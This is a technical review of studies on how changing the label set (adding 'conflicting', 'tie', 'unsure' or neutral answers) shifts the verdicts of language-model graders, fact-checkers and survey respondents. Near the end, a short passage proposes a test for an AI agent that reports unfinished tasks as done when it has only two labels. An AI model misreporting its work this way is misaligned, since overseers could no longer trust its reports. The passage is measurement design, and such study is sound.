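Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested language models that check claims against evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims. Human annotators gathered evidence for each claim and labeled it as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Xu used 150 claims with the last label, 100 one-sided claims (half supported, half refuted) and 35 without enough evidence. The models received the annotators' evidence directly, so a poor search couldn't make them miss one side of a dispute.

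A panel of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, chose each label by majority vote. The panel could answer "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information" in one run, and could also answer "conflicting" in the other.

| | Three labels | With "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims: panel chose a side | 88.7% | 18.7% |
| Conflicting claims: panel answered "conflicting" | | 77.3% |
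| One-sided claims: panel chose the right side | 95% | 78% |
| One-sided claims: panel answered "conflicting" | | 17% |
| One-sided claims: panel chose the wrong side | at most 5% | 1% |

The panel correctly gave the new label to 116 of the 150 conflicting claims. Of these, a net 105 moved from "supports" or "refutes", and the other 11 came from claims on which the panel had previously taken no side. On the 100 one-sided claims, the panel wrongly used the new label 17 times, and the number of correct verdicts also fell by 17.

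Xu's totals limit how many crossovers there can have been, as the last row of the table shows. With four labels, the panel chose the wrong side of one one-sided claim, so at most one claim can have moved from the right side to the wrong side. With three labels, it missed at most five, so at most five can have moved from the wrong side to the right side. There were therefore at most six crossovers in 100, and there may have been none. Xu didn't repeat the requests, so nobody knows how many crossovers chance alone would have produced.

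For the conflicting claims, the only such limit is the 28 that were still labelled "supports" or "refutes". Xu's rates combine these two labels, so they don't show the odds between them, and the study doesn't test IIA. The prompts' instructions also differed. The four-label prompt describes four situations in which the grader should prefer "conflicting", gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting", and forbids the grader to turn such a claim into "refutes". Because that ban applies to "refutes" but not "supports", it could shift the odds between them whether or not the longer list of labels has any effect.

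Xu repeated the comparison on claims made from Wikipedia sentences. Each claim was paired with two versions of a sentence, from before and after an edit, one supporting the claim and the other refuting it. The panel chose a side on 77 percent of these pairs when it had three labels and on 30 percent when it had four. Some of the edits are probably updates, such as a new population figure, and a grader that chooses the later sentence in those pairs has made no mistake.

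Part of the remaining 18.7 percent on AVeriTeC comes from the voting. The panel took a side on 27 conflicting claims for which all three votes were usable, and on 13 of these, one model declined to take a side but was outvoted. If a single vote for "conflicting" had been enough, the panel would have taken a side on 10 percent of the conflicting claims, but it would also have found the right side of 67 percent of one-sided claims instead of 78 percent.

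### Graders that choose a side anyway

Xu then tested four newer models one at a time with the four-label list. Xu gave them either the detailed prompt or a neutral one that explained each label in a single clause.

| Grader | Chose a side on conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Chose a side on conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Answered "conflicting" on one-sided claims, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
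| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 18% |

An operator who adds "conflicting" with hardly any explanation can therefore expect these graders to choose a side on about three in five conflicting claims. Both columns use the same list, so the differences of 15 to 38 points between them come from the wording alone. A medium-length prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the ban but dropped the four situations and the examples. It worked as well as the detailed prompt for GPT-5.6 Terra and nearly as well for Claude Sonnet 5, but the other two graders did much worse without the examples.

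Xu is inconsistent about how the detailed prompt affects one-sided claims, writing in one place that the neutral prompt produces fewer false "conflicting" verdicts and in another that the detailed prompt does. The first is more plausible, because graders use the label less on conflicting claims under the neutral prompt and so probably also use it less on one-sided ones. If so, the detailed prompt stops Mistral Small 4 from taking a side on 57 conflicting claims but adds 15 false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims. For Claude Sonnet 5 the trade-off is much better, since the detailed prompt stops it from taking a side on 51 conflicting claims and adds only 3 false "conflicting" verdicts.

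The graders also chose a side on 9 to 29 percent of the 35 claims that lacked evidence, where they should have answered "not enough information". The rates are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that the graders underuse both labels that avoid taking a side, not only the one for conflict.

To test whether the graders had overlooked the other side, Xu asked each one in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a word-for-word quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had graded correctly, Terra reported both only 8 percent of the time and Sonnet 12 percent. The other two graders failed a check Xu had set in advance, so their answers don't count.

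These two graders could therefore usually find the opposing evidence when asked about it, but that doesn't necessarily mean their verdicts were wrong. For example, the evidence on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The annotators labeled this claim "conflicting". The three-model panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many careful readers would agree with the panel.

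People also disagree about which claims deserve the label. When two reviewers reread 20 of the claims under the same written rubric, one marked three as conflicts to preserve and the other marked two, with no overlap. Xu planned a full human check but didn't complete it, and describes all the rates as relative to the annotators' labels. Some of the apparent under-use may be reasonable disagreement with those labels.

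Xu also tried to fix the problem by having each grader list the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then chose a side on 18 percent of the conflicting claims, down from 29, but it also labeled 20 percent of the one-sided claims "conflicting", up from 9. The change removed 17 errors and added 11. Mostly, the model was using "conflicting" more often for both kinds of claim. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, listing the evidence removed 14 errors and added none, while Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

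Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and the same claims, and the verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. The model chose a side on 48 percent of the conflicting claims on one service and 39 percent on the other. A researcher who tested the short list of labels on one service and the long list on the other could mistake that gap for an effect of the added label.

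These graders write a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and by the time they write the verdict, the reasoning has settled it. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict had a median token probability of 1.000 at the moment the model wrote it. On all 57 conflicting claims where it chose a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. Log-odds from those probabilities would be enormous and would reveal almost nothing about how close the decision was. To measure that for a grader that reasons first, the operator has to repeat the request and count the verdicts.

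### "Cannot assess"

A grader can also abstain because it lacks what it needs to judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on 5,003 judgments from nine sets of human-graded texts. On the two yes-or-no sets, Jev's labels were "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". On the other seven, which include essays and chatbot replies, its labels were the levels of a scale plus "cannot assess / not applicable".

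Both decision models also offer a scoring mode with the same levels but no "cannot assess" option, which looks like a way to test how removing that option affects the choice of levels. In this mode, Jev was significantly more accurate on four of the seven scales and never significantly less accurate. On single turns of dialogue, its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 66.7 percent. The Decider was significantly more accurate on two scales and significantly less accurate on two others.

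The scoring mode also uses a different rule to turn probabilities into a verdict. With the longer list, Rao and Callison-Burch took the most probable label. In the scoring mode, they took the average level, weighted by probability, and rounded it. If a text has a probability of 0.40 for level 2, 0.30 for level 3 and 0.30 for level 4, the most probable level is 2, but the average is 2.9, which rounds to 3. Because the verdict can change even when the probabilities don't, these results don't test IIA. To find out what "cannot assess" does, an operator would need to apply the same rule to both lists.

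Abstentions also dropped out of the accuracy figures, which can flatter a grader in the same way as dropping "partly correct" verdicts.

### When "tie" is right and when it isn't

"Tie" is the most common middle label for graders that compare two responses, and graders both under-use and over-use it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) wanted to stop graders from rewarding responses that merely look well sourced. They changed only the instructions and kept the labels "A", "B" and "tie" throughout, so they didn't test IIA either.

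In the first kind of pair, one response also had source titles, citation markers or a block of quoted evidence. The right verdict was "tie", because the content was otherwise the same. When the instructions simply asked for the better response, GPT-5.5 answered "tie" 14 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 49 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 53 percent. Nearly all the other verdicts went to the response with the citations. Claude and DeepSeek did answer "tie" every time when both responses were identical plain text. Under the strictest instructions, all three graders answered "tie" for every pair of the first kind.

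In the other two kinds of pair, both responses gave the same final answer, but the one with citations was weaker. In the borderline pairs, it was a little less specific. Two human annotators compared the responses, and 96 percent of their verdicts were ties. In the pairs with a real gap, the weaker response left out a necessary step in its reasoning. Here 9 percent of the human verdicts were ties, and both annotators preferred the complete response in 91 of 100 pairs.

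The table shows how often each grader answered "tie", in percent, as the instructions became stricter.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5, borderline | Claude, borderline | DeepSeek, borderline | GPT-5.5, real gap | Claude, real gap | DeepSeek, real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 32.2 | 51.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Don't prefer a response merely for looking cited | 78.5 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
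| Ignore citations, length and polish | 99.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| Correctness first, then support and reasoning | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Tie if both final answers are correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "tie". On pairs with the same content, it is correct. On borderline pairs, it is a reasonable expression of doubt, since people mostly call these pairs ties too. On pairs with a real gap, it misses a difference that people can see. One overall tie rate would combine all three, so a rise in it could mean the grader is doing better or worse.

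The last row shouldn't count against the graders, because those instructions told them to ignore differences in reasoning when both final answers were correct, and they mostly did. The fourth row is more worrying, because those instructions allowed the grader to break a tie using the quality of the reasoning. Claude still answered "tie" in at least one of the two orders on 42 of the 100 pairs with a real gap, and DeepSeek did so on 33. People had seen a tie in only 5 of Claude's 42 pairs and 5 of DeepSeek's 33.

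On the pairs with a real gap, the extra ties all replaced choices of the better response. Under the fourth instruction, Claude chose the better response 71.5 percent of the time, down from 100, and never chose the weaker one. On the borderline pairs, the extra ties replaced choices of the weaker response instead. GPT-5.5 first chose the weaker response 50.5 percent of the time and the better one 17.3 percent. After the mild warning about citations, it never chose the weaker one and chose the better one 21.5 percent of the time.

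That is a very large change in the odds between the outer labels, and the list had the same three labels throughout. The researchers intended this change, since the warning told the grader to discount citations. But it shows that if an operator adds "tie" to a list and rewrites the instructions at the same time, the rewriting alone could move the odds by more than any label effect in the classifier studies.

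An instruction that works for one grader can make another call far too many ties. On the pairs with a real gap, the open model Gemma-3-12B went from 3 percent ties under the third instruction to 57 percent under the fourth, while Qwen2.5-14B, also an open model, went from 10 percent to 8 percent.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the damage by splitting the grading into two steps. The grader first rewrote both responses into a fixed form that left out citations but kept the reasoning and noted any missing steps, then compared the two forms. With this method, the three commercial graders called every pair with the same content a tie, and when one response was actually better, they chose it 97 to 100 percent of the time. The method costs more than five times as much as a single request. The form also has a field for missing support, so the graders may already have done much of the judging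 while rewriting.

### A grader that hardly ever says "tie"

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the opposite tendency. The task was to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 first scored each response separately from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, so the two responses received equal scores in 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 then compared the two responses side by side and could answer "A", "B" or "tie", it chose "tie" for only 3.9 percent of the pairs.

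In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal but the reference scores that came with the data favored one response. GPT-5 chose a side in 97.9 percent of these pairs and was right 78.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3 percent when the reference scores were close and 94.1 percent when they were far apart. GPT-5 could usually detect a difference that the equal scores did not show, so choosing a side was usually better than calling a tie.

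Those pairs, though, leave out by design every case in which the reference scores were also equal. Landesberg's figures allow a rough estimate for these missing cases. About 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs had equal scores, so about 520 must have had equal reference scores too. GPT-5 answered "tie" about 270 times in all, and about 80 of those were among the 3,662. Even if all the other ties, about 190, were among those 520, GPT-5 chose a side on at least three-fifths of the pairs that were equal on both sets of scores, where "tie" would have been a sensible verdict.

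If a grader picks a side between two equal responses, that does no harm when someone just needs one of them to send to a customer. But someone who counts wins to compare two models may mistake a meaningless pick for a sign of quality. The study doesn't test IIA, because it compares separate scoring with side-by-side comparison rather than label lists with and without "tie".

If the picks between near-equals are arbitrary, they should also vary when the same comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026) measured this in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. For each of 29 tasks, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two good responses 50 times and scored each response separately 50 times. The two responses' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. In the comparisons, an average of 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed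 from the most common verdict on the same task. On 8 of the 29 tasks, the figure was above 20 percent for each model.

Yagubyan describes the comparisons as forced choices, but "tie" was a possible outcome. For one task, 56 percent of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which can't happen with two labels. With three, each label must have received at least 12 percent. So the option to call a tie didn't stop these graders from naming different winners on different runs. The study had no condition without "tie", so it didn't test IIA.

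Some of the instability may come from the order of the two responses rather than run-to-run noise, because the order also changed at random between repeats. GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of the 29 tasks. The close scores also don't prove that the responses were equally good. They averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to score a better response higher.

On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50, and 15 for the least stable tasks. On tasks like these, a researcher who compared one verdict from a list with "tie" against one from a list without it would see many crossovers that the label didn't cause.

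### Partial credit

People don't apply labels like "partly correct" consistently either, which is another difficulty. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) had a grader mark answers to three-part questions. The model that wrote the answers had reference material for only some of the parts and was supposed to answer only those. The grader's labels included "correct answer", "correct withhold" for a part that the model rightly left unanswered, and "unsupported claim".

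In the first round, Mohammadi labeled 30 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with the grader on 28. In the other two, the answer was correct but also contained something that wasn't in the material. No label covered that case, so Mohammadi added a middle label, "answer plus claim". In the next round, agreement fell to 18 of 30.

The new label may not be what lowered agreement, because each round used a fresh random sample of ten responses and the second sample may have been harder. Mohammadi attributes five of the second round's 12 disagreements to his own mistakes, four of which concerned refusals and had nothing to do with added claims. Without those five mistakes, agreement would have been 23 of 30. In three other cases, the grader had missed an added claim, and the last four were borderline.

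A longer list also gives two raters more ways to disagree, even if their other judgments stay the same. Two raters who both used to say "correct answer" may now split between that and "answer plus claim". In a third round, the raters agreed on 20 of 30 cases, and most of the disagreements were of this kind. The pilot doesn't test IIA, because Mohammadi and the grader would both have needed to label the same responses with both lists to separate such splits from real crossovers.

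Graders can differ a lot in how often they use a middle label. Mohammadi had two graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, mark the same answers with the same list of labels. When Haiku had written the answers, Haiku used the middle label "answer plus claim" on 25 percent of the parts that the material covered, and Sonnet used it on 56 percent. When the small open model Llama 3.1 8B had written them, Haiku used it on 26 percent and Sonnet on 41 percent. The graders in AgentJudgeBench also differed in how often they gave half marks.

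Those differences also changed which model looked better. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, the share of parts with the right verdict was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku's own answers than for Llama's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader, it was 2 points lower for Haiku's answers, a difference well within the margin of error.

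## What happens when a model is asked about its own answers, values or preferences?

Researchers use language models to grade others' work, but they also ask the models about themselves, usually with a fixed list of answers to choose from. Some of these questions are about the model's own work, such as whether the answer it just gave is right. Others are about its values or preferences, such as how important family is or which of two patients should get a kidney.

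If adding "unsure" to the list of labels changes a model's verdict on the same answer from "correct" to "incorrect", one of the two verdicts was wrong, and an answer key shows which. There is no answer key for the values a model states, and if those change when the list of options changes, the model may have no settled preference.

### A values survey with one answer removed

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than a hundred countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, put some of its questions to LaMDA and PaLM, two language models that Google was developing in 2022. For each question, Johnson obtained the probabilities of all the answers on the survey's scale and rescaled them to add up to 1.

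Removing an answer with very little probability could change the relative probabilities of the others. Johnson gives the example of asking "How important is family in your life?" with and without the answer "not at all important".

| | Full list | "Not at all important" removed | Removed, if IIA held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 75% | 84% to 92% |
| Not very important | 7% | 15% | 7% to 8% |
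| All other answers | 9% | 10% | 0% to 9% |
| Odds, very to not very important | 12 | 5 | 12 |

The odds fall from 12 to 5, a shift of −0.88 nats. The example also violates regularity, because restoring "not at all important" to the list raises "very important" from 75 to 84 percent.

The removed answer is at the end of the scale, which could explain part of the shift. Without it, "not very important" also has to cover the view that family doesn't matter at all, so it should gain the missing answer's probability. But that alone would have left "very important" at 84 percent. The shift is also the opposite of the compromise effect, under which "not very important" should be chosen more often when a more extreme answer is available below it.

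These numbers are probably an illustration. Johnson writes that the model "might" assign them, and gives no count of questions, table of results or repeated runs for this finding. But the 84 percent matches a figure Johnson reports elsewhere for one version of PaLM on the same question, so that number may be a measurement. The thesis is evidence that such shifts happened repeatedly, but it doesn't show how large they usually were. Nobody can rerun the test, because Google has retired the models.

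If the figures are real, the prompt must have included the list of answers. Johnson describes scoring each answer separately and then rescaling the scores. With this method, if the prompt contained only the question, removing one answer couldn't change the ratio between two others. Averaging over several wordings of the question, as Johnson did, can change the ratio, because the rescaling factor differs from one wording to the next. But it can't lower "very important", because removing an answer and rescaling never reduces any of the others.

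### Social preferences with a neutral answer

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested the effect of adding a neutral answer on a much larger scale. They used 19 openly released models, concentrating on ten, and questions from five collections that researchers use to detect social bias. By design, the questions leave out the information needed to answer them. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must pick which was the secretary.

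That is the comparative format. In the isolated format, the model gets a yes-or-no question about one person, such as whether the woman was the secretary. The added answer was "Prefer not to answer" in the comparative format and "Skip" in the isolated one. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and Marcuzzi and colleagues collected 25 responses to each prompt.

To measure a preference in the comparative format, they dropped the neutral answers, took each side's share of the rest, and subtracted one share from the other. They call the average difference over all prompts the parity gap. A split of 60 to 40 is a gap of 20 points, and a gap of 0 means no overall preference. The table gives the size of the gap, whichever side it favors, for the ten main models on questions about gender.

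| Question | Neutral answer taken | Gap fell by 5 points or more | Gap rose by 5 points or more | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder? (StereoSet) | 0.4% to 19.6% | 0 models | 1 model | 58 to 64 |
| Which sentence is odder? (RedditBias) | 0.5% to 43.6% | 0 models | 4 models | 69 to 82 |
| Who was the secretary? (BBQ) | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 models | 0 models | 34 to 5 |
| Who should get the kidney? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 38.4% to 98.0% | 4 models | 2 models | 77 to 33 |
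| Who wrote the toxic message? (DecodingTrust) | 0% to 84.0% | 0 models | 3 models | 45 to 63 |

In the isolated format, the same models skipped less often, at most 47 percent of the time on any set of questions.

In Marcuzzi and colleagues' results, adding the neutral answer moved a preference by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and question set, and in 42 of 95 across all 19 models. These figures don't support their conclusion that the neutral answer has only a marginal effect and "rarely" moves a preference by more than 5 points.

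Many of the falls may come from the scoring, though. When all the usable responses to a prompt were neutral, the prompt counted as an even split. Suppose a model prefers one side by 30 points on every prompt, and then gives only neutral answers to two-thirds of them. If its preference on the remaining third stays the same, its gap still falls to 10 points.

The overall gap can shrink even when the remaining definite answers show a stronger preference. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B could answer the BBQ questions neutrally, it did so 99.5 percent of the time, and its gap fell from 24 points to 8. That left about one definite answer for every eight prompts, so roughly seven-eighths of the prompts or more had none and counted as even splits. For the overall gap to be 8 points, the gap on the other prompts must have been at least about 60 points, a split of 80 to 20. Without the neutral option,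 the split over all prompts was 62 to 38. The few definite answers may have come from prompts on which the model's preference was strong all along.

The rises are harder to explain this way. The scoring removes neutral answers prompt by prompt, so the gap would stay the same if the neutral option drew the same fraction of answers from both sides. Unless a rise is due to chance, either the balance between the two sides shifted on some prompts, or the prompts that got only neutral answers were mostly ones where the model had leaned the other way. Marcuzzi and colleagues report no significance test for these changes.

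Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are choosing at random or can't tell. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked for these cases by searching for words such as "guess" and "unsure", which must have produced some false positives. When such words appeared in both orders of a StereoSet pair, the ten models still picked the same sentence 59 to 82 percent of the time, whereas random choices would agree half the time. A neutral answer that replaces such choices would therefore probably take more from the favored side than from the other.

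The isolated format's parity gap compares how often the model answers "yes" about each group, so it can't show how adding a label changes the odds of "yes" against "no". Suppose adding "Skip" changes the answers for each of two groups, men and women, from 80 "yes" and 20 "no" to 40 "yes", 40 "no" and 20 "Skip". The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, but the gap is 0 before and after.

### Why the results look so different

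In Johnson's example, the parity gap between the two answers fell from 85 points to 67. Only four of the 50 changes in the comparative format were larger.

Johnson removed an answer, while Marcuzzi and colleagues added one. That difference can't matter when a model gets each list in a separate request, because nothing in its input shows which list came first. The meaning of the answer is more likely to matter. "Not at all important" is a level on the scale, and when it is missing, the next level has to include the answers that would have gone there. "Prefer not to answer" is an abstention, and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that even a middle answer isn't the same as permission not to answer.

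Averaging may explain more of the contrast. In the tests on Jev, an unrelated label typically moved the log-odds by about 0.20 nats, but the average shift was only 0.05 nats because opposite shifts canceled out. Starting from an even split, these shifts correspond to parity gaps of 10 and 2.5 points. A study that reported only average gaps would have found almost no problem with Jev, while Johnson's example is a single question that illustrates a failure.

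The models also differ. Johnson read probabilities from 2022 models, while Marcuzzi and colleagues sampled from newer models that reason before they answer. Neither study included the other's kind of question, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

### Indifference between countries

Whether a neutral answer seems to remove a preference can also depend on how the answers are scored. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited a study in which language models chose between outcomes such as saving 10 lives in the United States and saving 10 lives in Nigeria. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, the model they tested ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, the countries' scores were more alike. They conclude that the original findings don't replicate when a model can express indifference.

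Scores can become more even while the odds stay the same. Suppose a model picks one country 80 times in 100 and another 20 times, which gives the first a score of 0.80. After a neutral answer is added, the model chooses it 90 times in 100, the first country 8 times and the second twice. If each neutral answer counts as half, the first country's score drops to 0.53, although the odds are still 4 to 1. A researcher who drops the neutral answers would still report 0.80. Both scores are accurate, because the model now seldom states a preference but favors the first country as strongly as before when it does.

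Anyone could calculate the ratio directly from the responses published with *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), but only for models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. The researchers had nine models answer each of 126 five-answer questions from an American opinion survey, 50 times with the middle answer and 50 times without it. They reported only the change in the two mild answers added together. If 20 responses leave "kept about as is", that sum rises by 20 whether they divide evenly between "reduced somewhat" and "increased somewhat" or all go to one of them.

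### A model's verdict on its own answer

No study seems to have asked a model to grade the same set of its own answers both with and without an "unsure" label. Existing methods each use one format. *LUMOS* (2026) offers the labels "correct" and "incorrect". *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) asks the model whether it believes its answer is correct and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) offers "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure", scored 1, 0 and 0.5. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses no labels and asks for the probability that the answer is wrong.

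An average score from the three-label format doesn't show the odds between "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose a model calls 80 of its answers correct and 20 incorrect, an average of 0.80, and then chooses "I am not sure" for 20 of the 100 when that label is added.

| "I am not sure" takes | Correct | Incorrect | Average score | Odds, correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from each side | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 7 |
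| 16 from "correct", 4 from "incorrect" | 64 | 16 | 0.74 | 4 |
| 20 from "correct" | 60 | 20 | 0.70 | 3 |

The average stays the same in the case where the odds rise most, and falls in the case where they don't change.

A proper test would first have the model answer a set of questions and store the answers, so that it can grade the same answers with both lists of labels. A good model makes few mistakes, which leaves few wrong answers to grade. For multiple-choice questions, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* solves this by writing each possible answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. The model didn't choose these answers, so a researcher should analyze them separately from the stored ones.

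The model would then grade each stored answer with and without the label "unsure", under the same controls as in a test of a grader. The researcher would report the shifts in log-odds and the excess crossovers separately for right and wrong answers. The researcher would also tell the model that the same answers came from another system, to test whether any shift is specific to self-grading.

Asking the model in another request for the probability that its answer is wrong would help to distinguish reasonable shifts from mistakes. "Unsure" should mainly take answers with intermediate probabilities. As with "partly correct", this may reasonably change the odds between the outer labels, but an answer that moves from one outer label to the other is still a mistake.

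The same design would suit an AI agent that reports whether it has finished a task, with "partly done" added between "done" and "not done". The right result is easier to predict here because a partly finished task is not done, so every "partly done" report should replace a "not done" report. If some replace "done" reports instead, the agent was reporting unfinished tasks as done when it had only two labels.

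## Why do the other labels move?

When a label is added, every probability has to make room for it, but that alone can't change the odds between the other labels, because a softmax divides them all by the same total. The log-odds of "correct" against "incorrect" are the difference between their two scores, so they shift only if the scores themselves depend on the list:

ΔL = [change in the score of "correct"] − [change in the score of "incorrect"].

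If adding "partly correct" raises the scores of the other two labels by 0.5 each, the odds between them stay the same. If it raises one score by 0.5 and the other by 0.2, the log-odds shift by 0.3 nats.

The exception is a step after scoring that depends on the list of labels, such as Laya's temperature, which changes with the number of labels. But a temperature scales every gap between scores by the same factor, so it can't change which of two labels scores higher, and a switch from "incorrect" to "correct" must have another cause.

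### Reading the list as a whole

An unrelated label received about a thousandth of the probability in Jev but typically moved the log-odds by 0.2 nats. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the whole list together, so each label's score depends on the others. They had no access to the model's internals and didn't test this directly.

Whether labels can affect each other depends on how the developer built the model. A model that scores each label separately has no information about the others. According to Rajput and colleagues, Kev-4B works this way, and its odds barely moved in their tests.

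Laya puts the question, all the options and the text into one sequence, which a 28-layer network processes in a single pass to produce an internal state for each option. Two further layers use attention to update each option's state with information from the others before the model scores the options. An added option can therefore change the other options' scores at several points.

A language model used as a grader usually gets the list of labels in its prompt. Everything it computes after reading the list, including any reasoning it writes before the verdict, can depend on every label. The prompt readout had the largest shifts of the three models compared in the Jev study.

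Sometimes the cause is a lack of space. By default, Laya's instruction and options share 192 tokens, and the software shortens the options when they don't fit. It also cuts the end of the text if the whole sequence exceeds 512 tokens. Adding a label can therefore remove part of another label's definition or part of the text. In Khan and colleagues' tests, changing the limit changed none of 468 answers to 24-label questions with short options. With long options, accuracy fell to 4 or 5 percent, about the same as guessing. A version the researchers fine-tuned recovered to 38 percent when they raised the limit to 768 tokens.

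### Are the scores independent after all?

*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes decision models in general as scoring each label independently. In this account, the model reads the text once, and each label has its own "head", a final component that turns this reading into a score. Changing the list of labels only changes which heads are used. If Jev worked like this, its odds would not have shifted.

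But Li and Chen didn't test Jev. They tested six families of open models with the same kind of interface: Kev, Open-Jev, decider, this-that, Mica and Tiny-Jev. Of these, Rajput and colleagues tested only Kev.

The two studies also measured different things. Li and Chen took each model's probabilities on a full list, removed the labels that were not on a shorter list, and predicted that the model would choose the most probable remaining label. They then ran the model on the shorter list and compared its actual accuracy with the predicted accuracy. For lists of 15 random labels, the predicted and actual accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points for the seven models in their main comparison, and they were identical for Open-Jev-2B.

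Accuracy can stay the same while the odds change, as it did in Jev, so this result doesn't establish that the scores are independent. Some of Li and Chen's other results suggest that they aren't, even in Kev. The smallest version, Kev-0.8B, correctly classified 69.0 percent of 500 customer queries when it had all 150 labels. When Li and Chen cut each list to 15 labels that the model had selected, accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, a net loss of 34 correct answers. Independent scores would have given 69.0 percent again, because the model's original choice was still on the list. Kev-4B's accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the same test.

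If a model scored each label independently, the order of the labels couldn't affect the scores either. But when Li and Chen moved the right label to the top of those lists of 15, Kev-0.8B's accuracy fell from 62.2 to 42.6 percent. On lists of 15 random labels, the same move lowered it only from 86.2 to 83.2 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the nearly constant odds that Rajput and colleagues measured in Kev-4B. The two studies may have used different settings or questions. Wording matters, since rephrasing the question raised Kev-0.8B from 62.2 to 69.8 percent on the lists it had selected. Until somebody runs both tests on the same installation, Kev is a less certain example of separate scoring than either paper implies.

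Li and Chen also compared decision models with two language models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which read the labels in a prompt. Predicted accuracy was off by about 0.5 points for the decision models and by 1.6 to 15.8 points for the language models. This fits the idea that listing the labels in a prompt affects the scores more. But Li and Chen predicted the language models' accuracy on one random list of 15 labels from their answers on another. If both lists come from a set of 150 labels, they share only one or two wrong labels on average, so answers on the first are a poor guide to accuracy on the second.

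Khan and colleagues give clearer evidence that how a model is built matters, though their evidence is about the order of the labels. The released version of Laya changed its answer for 31 percent of texts across 24 random orders of 12 labels. A version trained on shuffled labels changed its answer for 11 percent, and a version that processes the labels in parallel changed its answer for none. Running these versions on lists with and without an added label would show whether the same changes to the model also stop the odds among the original labels from moving.

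### Similar labels compete for the same texts

If labels compete for texts, a new label should take most of its probability from the one it resembles. Competition explains the paraphrase results in Jev well. Nearly nine-tenths of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it paraphrased, and the average probabilities imply a shift of 0.35 nats, close to the measured 0.365.

Competition explains much less of the shift when the added label is merely similar to an existing one. In the bank messages, a label similar to the wrong one received about 1.3 percent of the probability. If all of that had come from a wrong label with a probability of 0.344, the average in the paraphrase test, the log-odds would have risen by 0.04 nats, but the average rise was 0.10. So the new label must also have changed the balance between the other two in some way other than taking probability from them.

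A shared subject isn't enough to make two labels strong competitors. When Khan and colleagues mixed support topics with personnel departments, fine-tuned Laya chose the right label over a wrong one in 97.4 percent of pairs when both came from the same set, and in 97.6 percent when they came from different sets. The released version showed the same pattern. On support tickets, the worst tenth of label pairs accounted for 32 percent of the comparisons that the right label lost in the released version, and 43 percent in the fine-tuned one. To find out which labels compete, an operator should look at the model's mistakes as well as the labels' topics.

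Li and Chen likewise found that their predictions were worse when the leading label had a strong rival. The error had a correlation of 0.75 with the rival's probability, but only 0.14 with the number of labels. This doesn't prove that competition caused the errors, because a small shift from any cause is more likely to change the top label when two labels are nearly tied.

### A new label changes what the old ones mean

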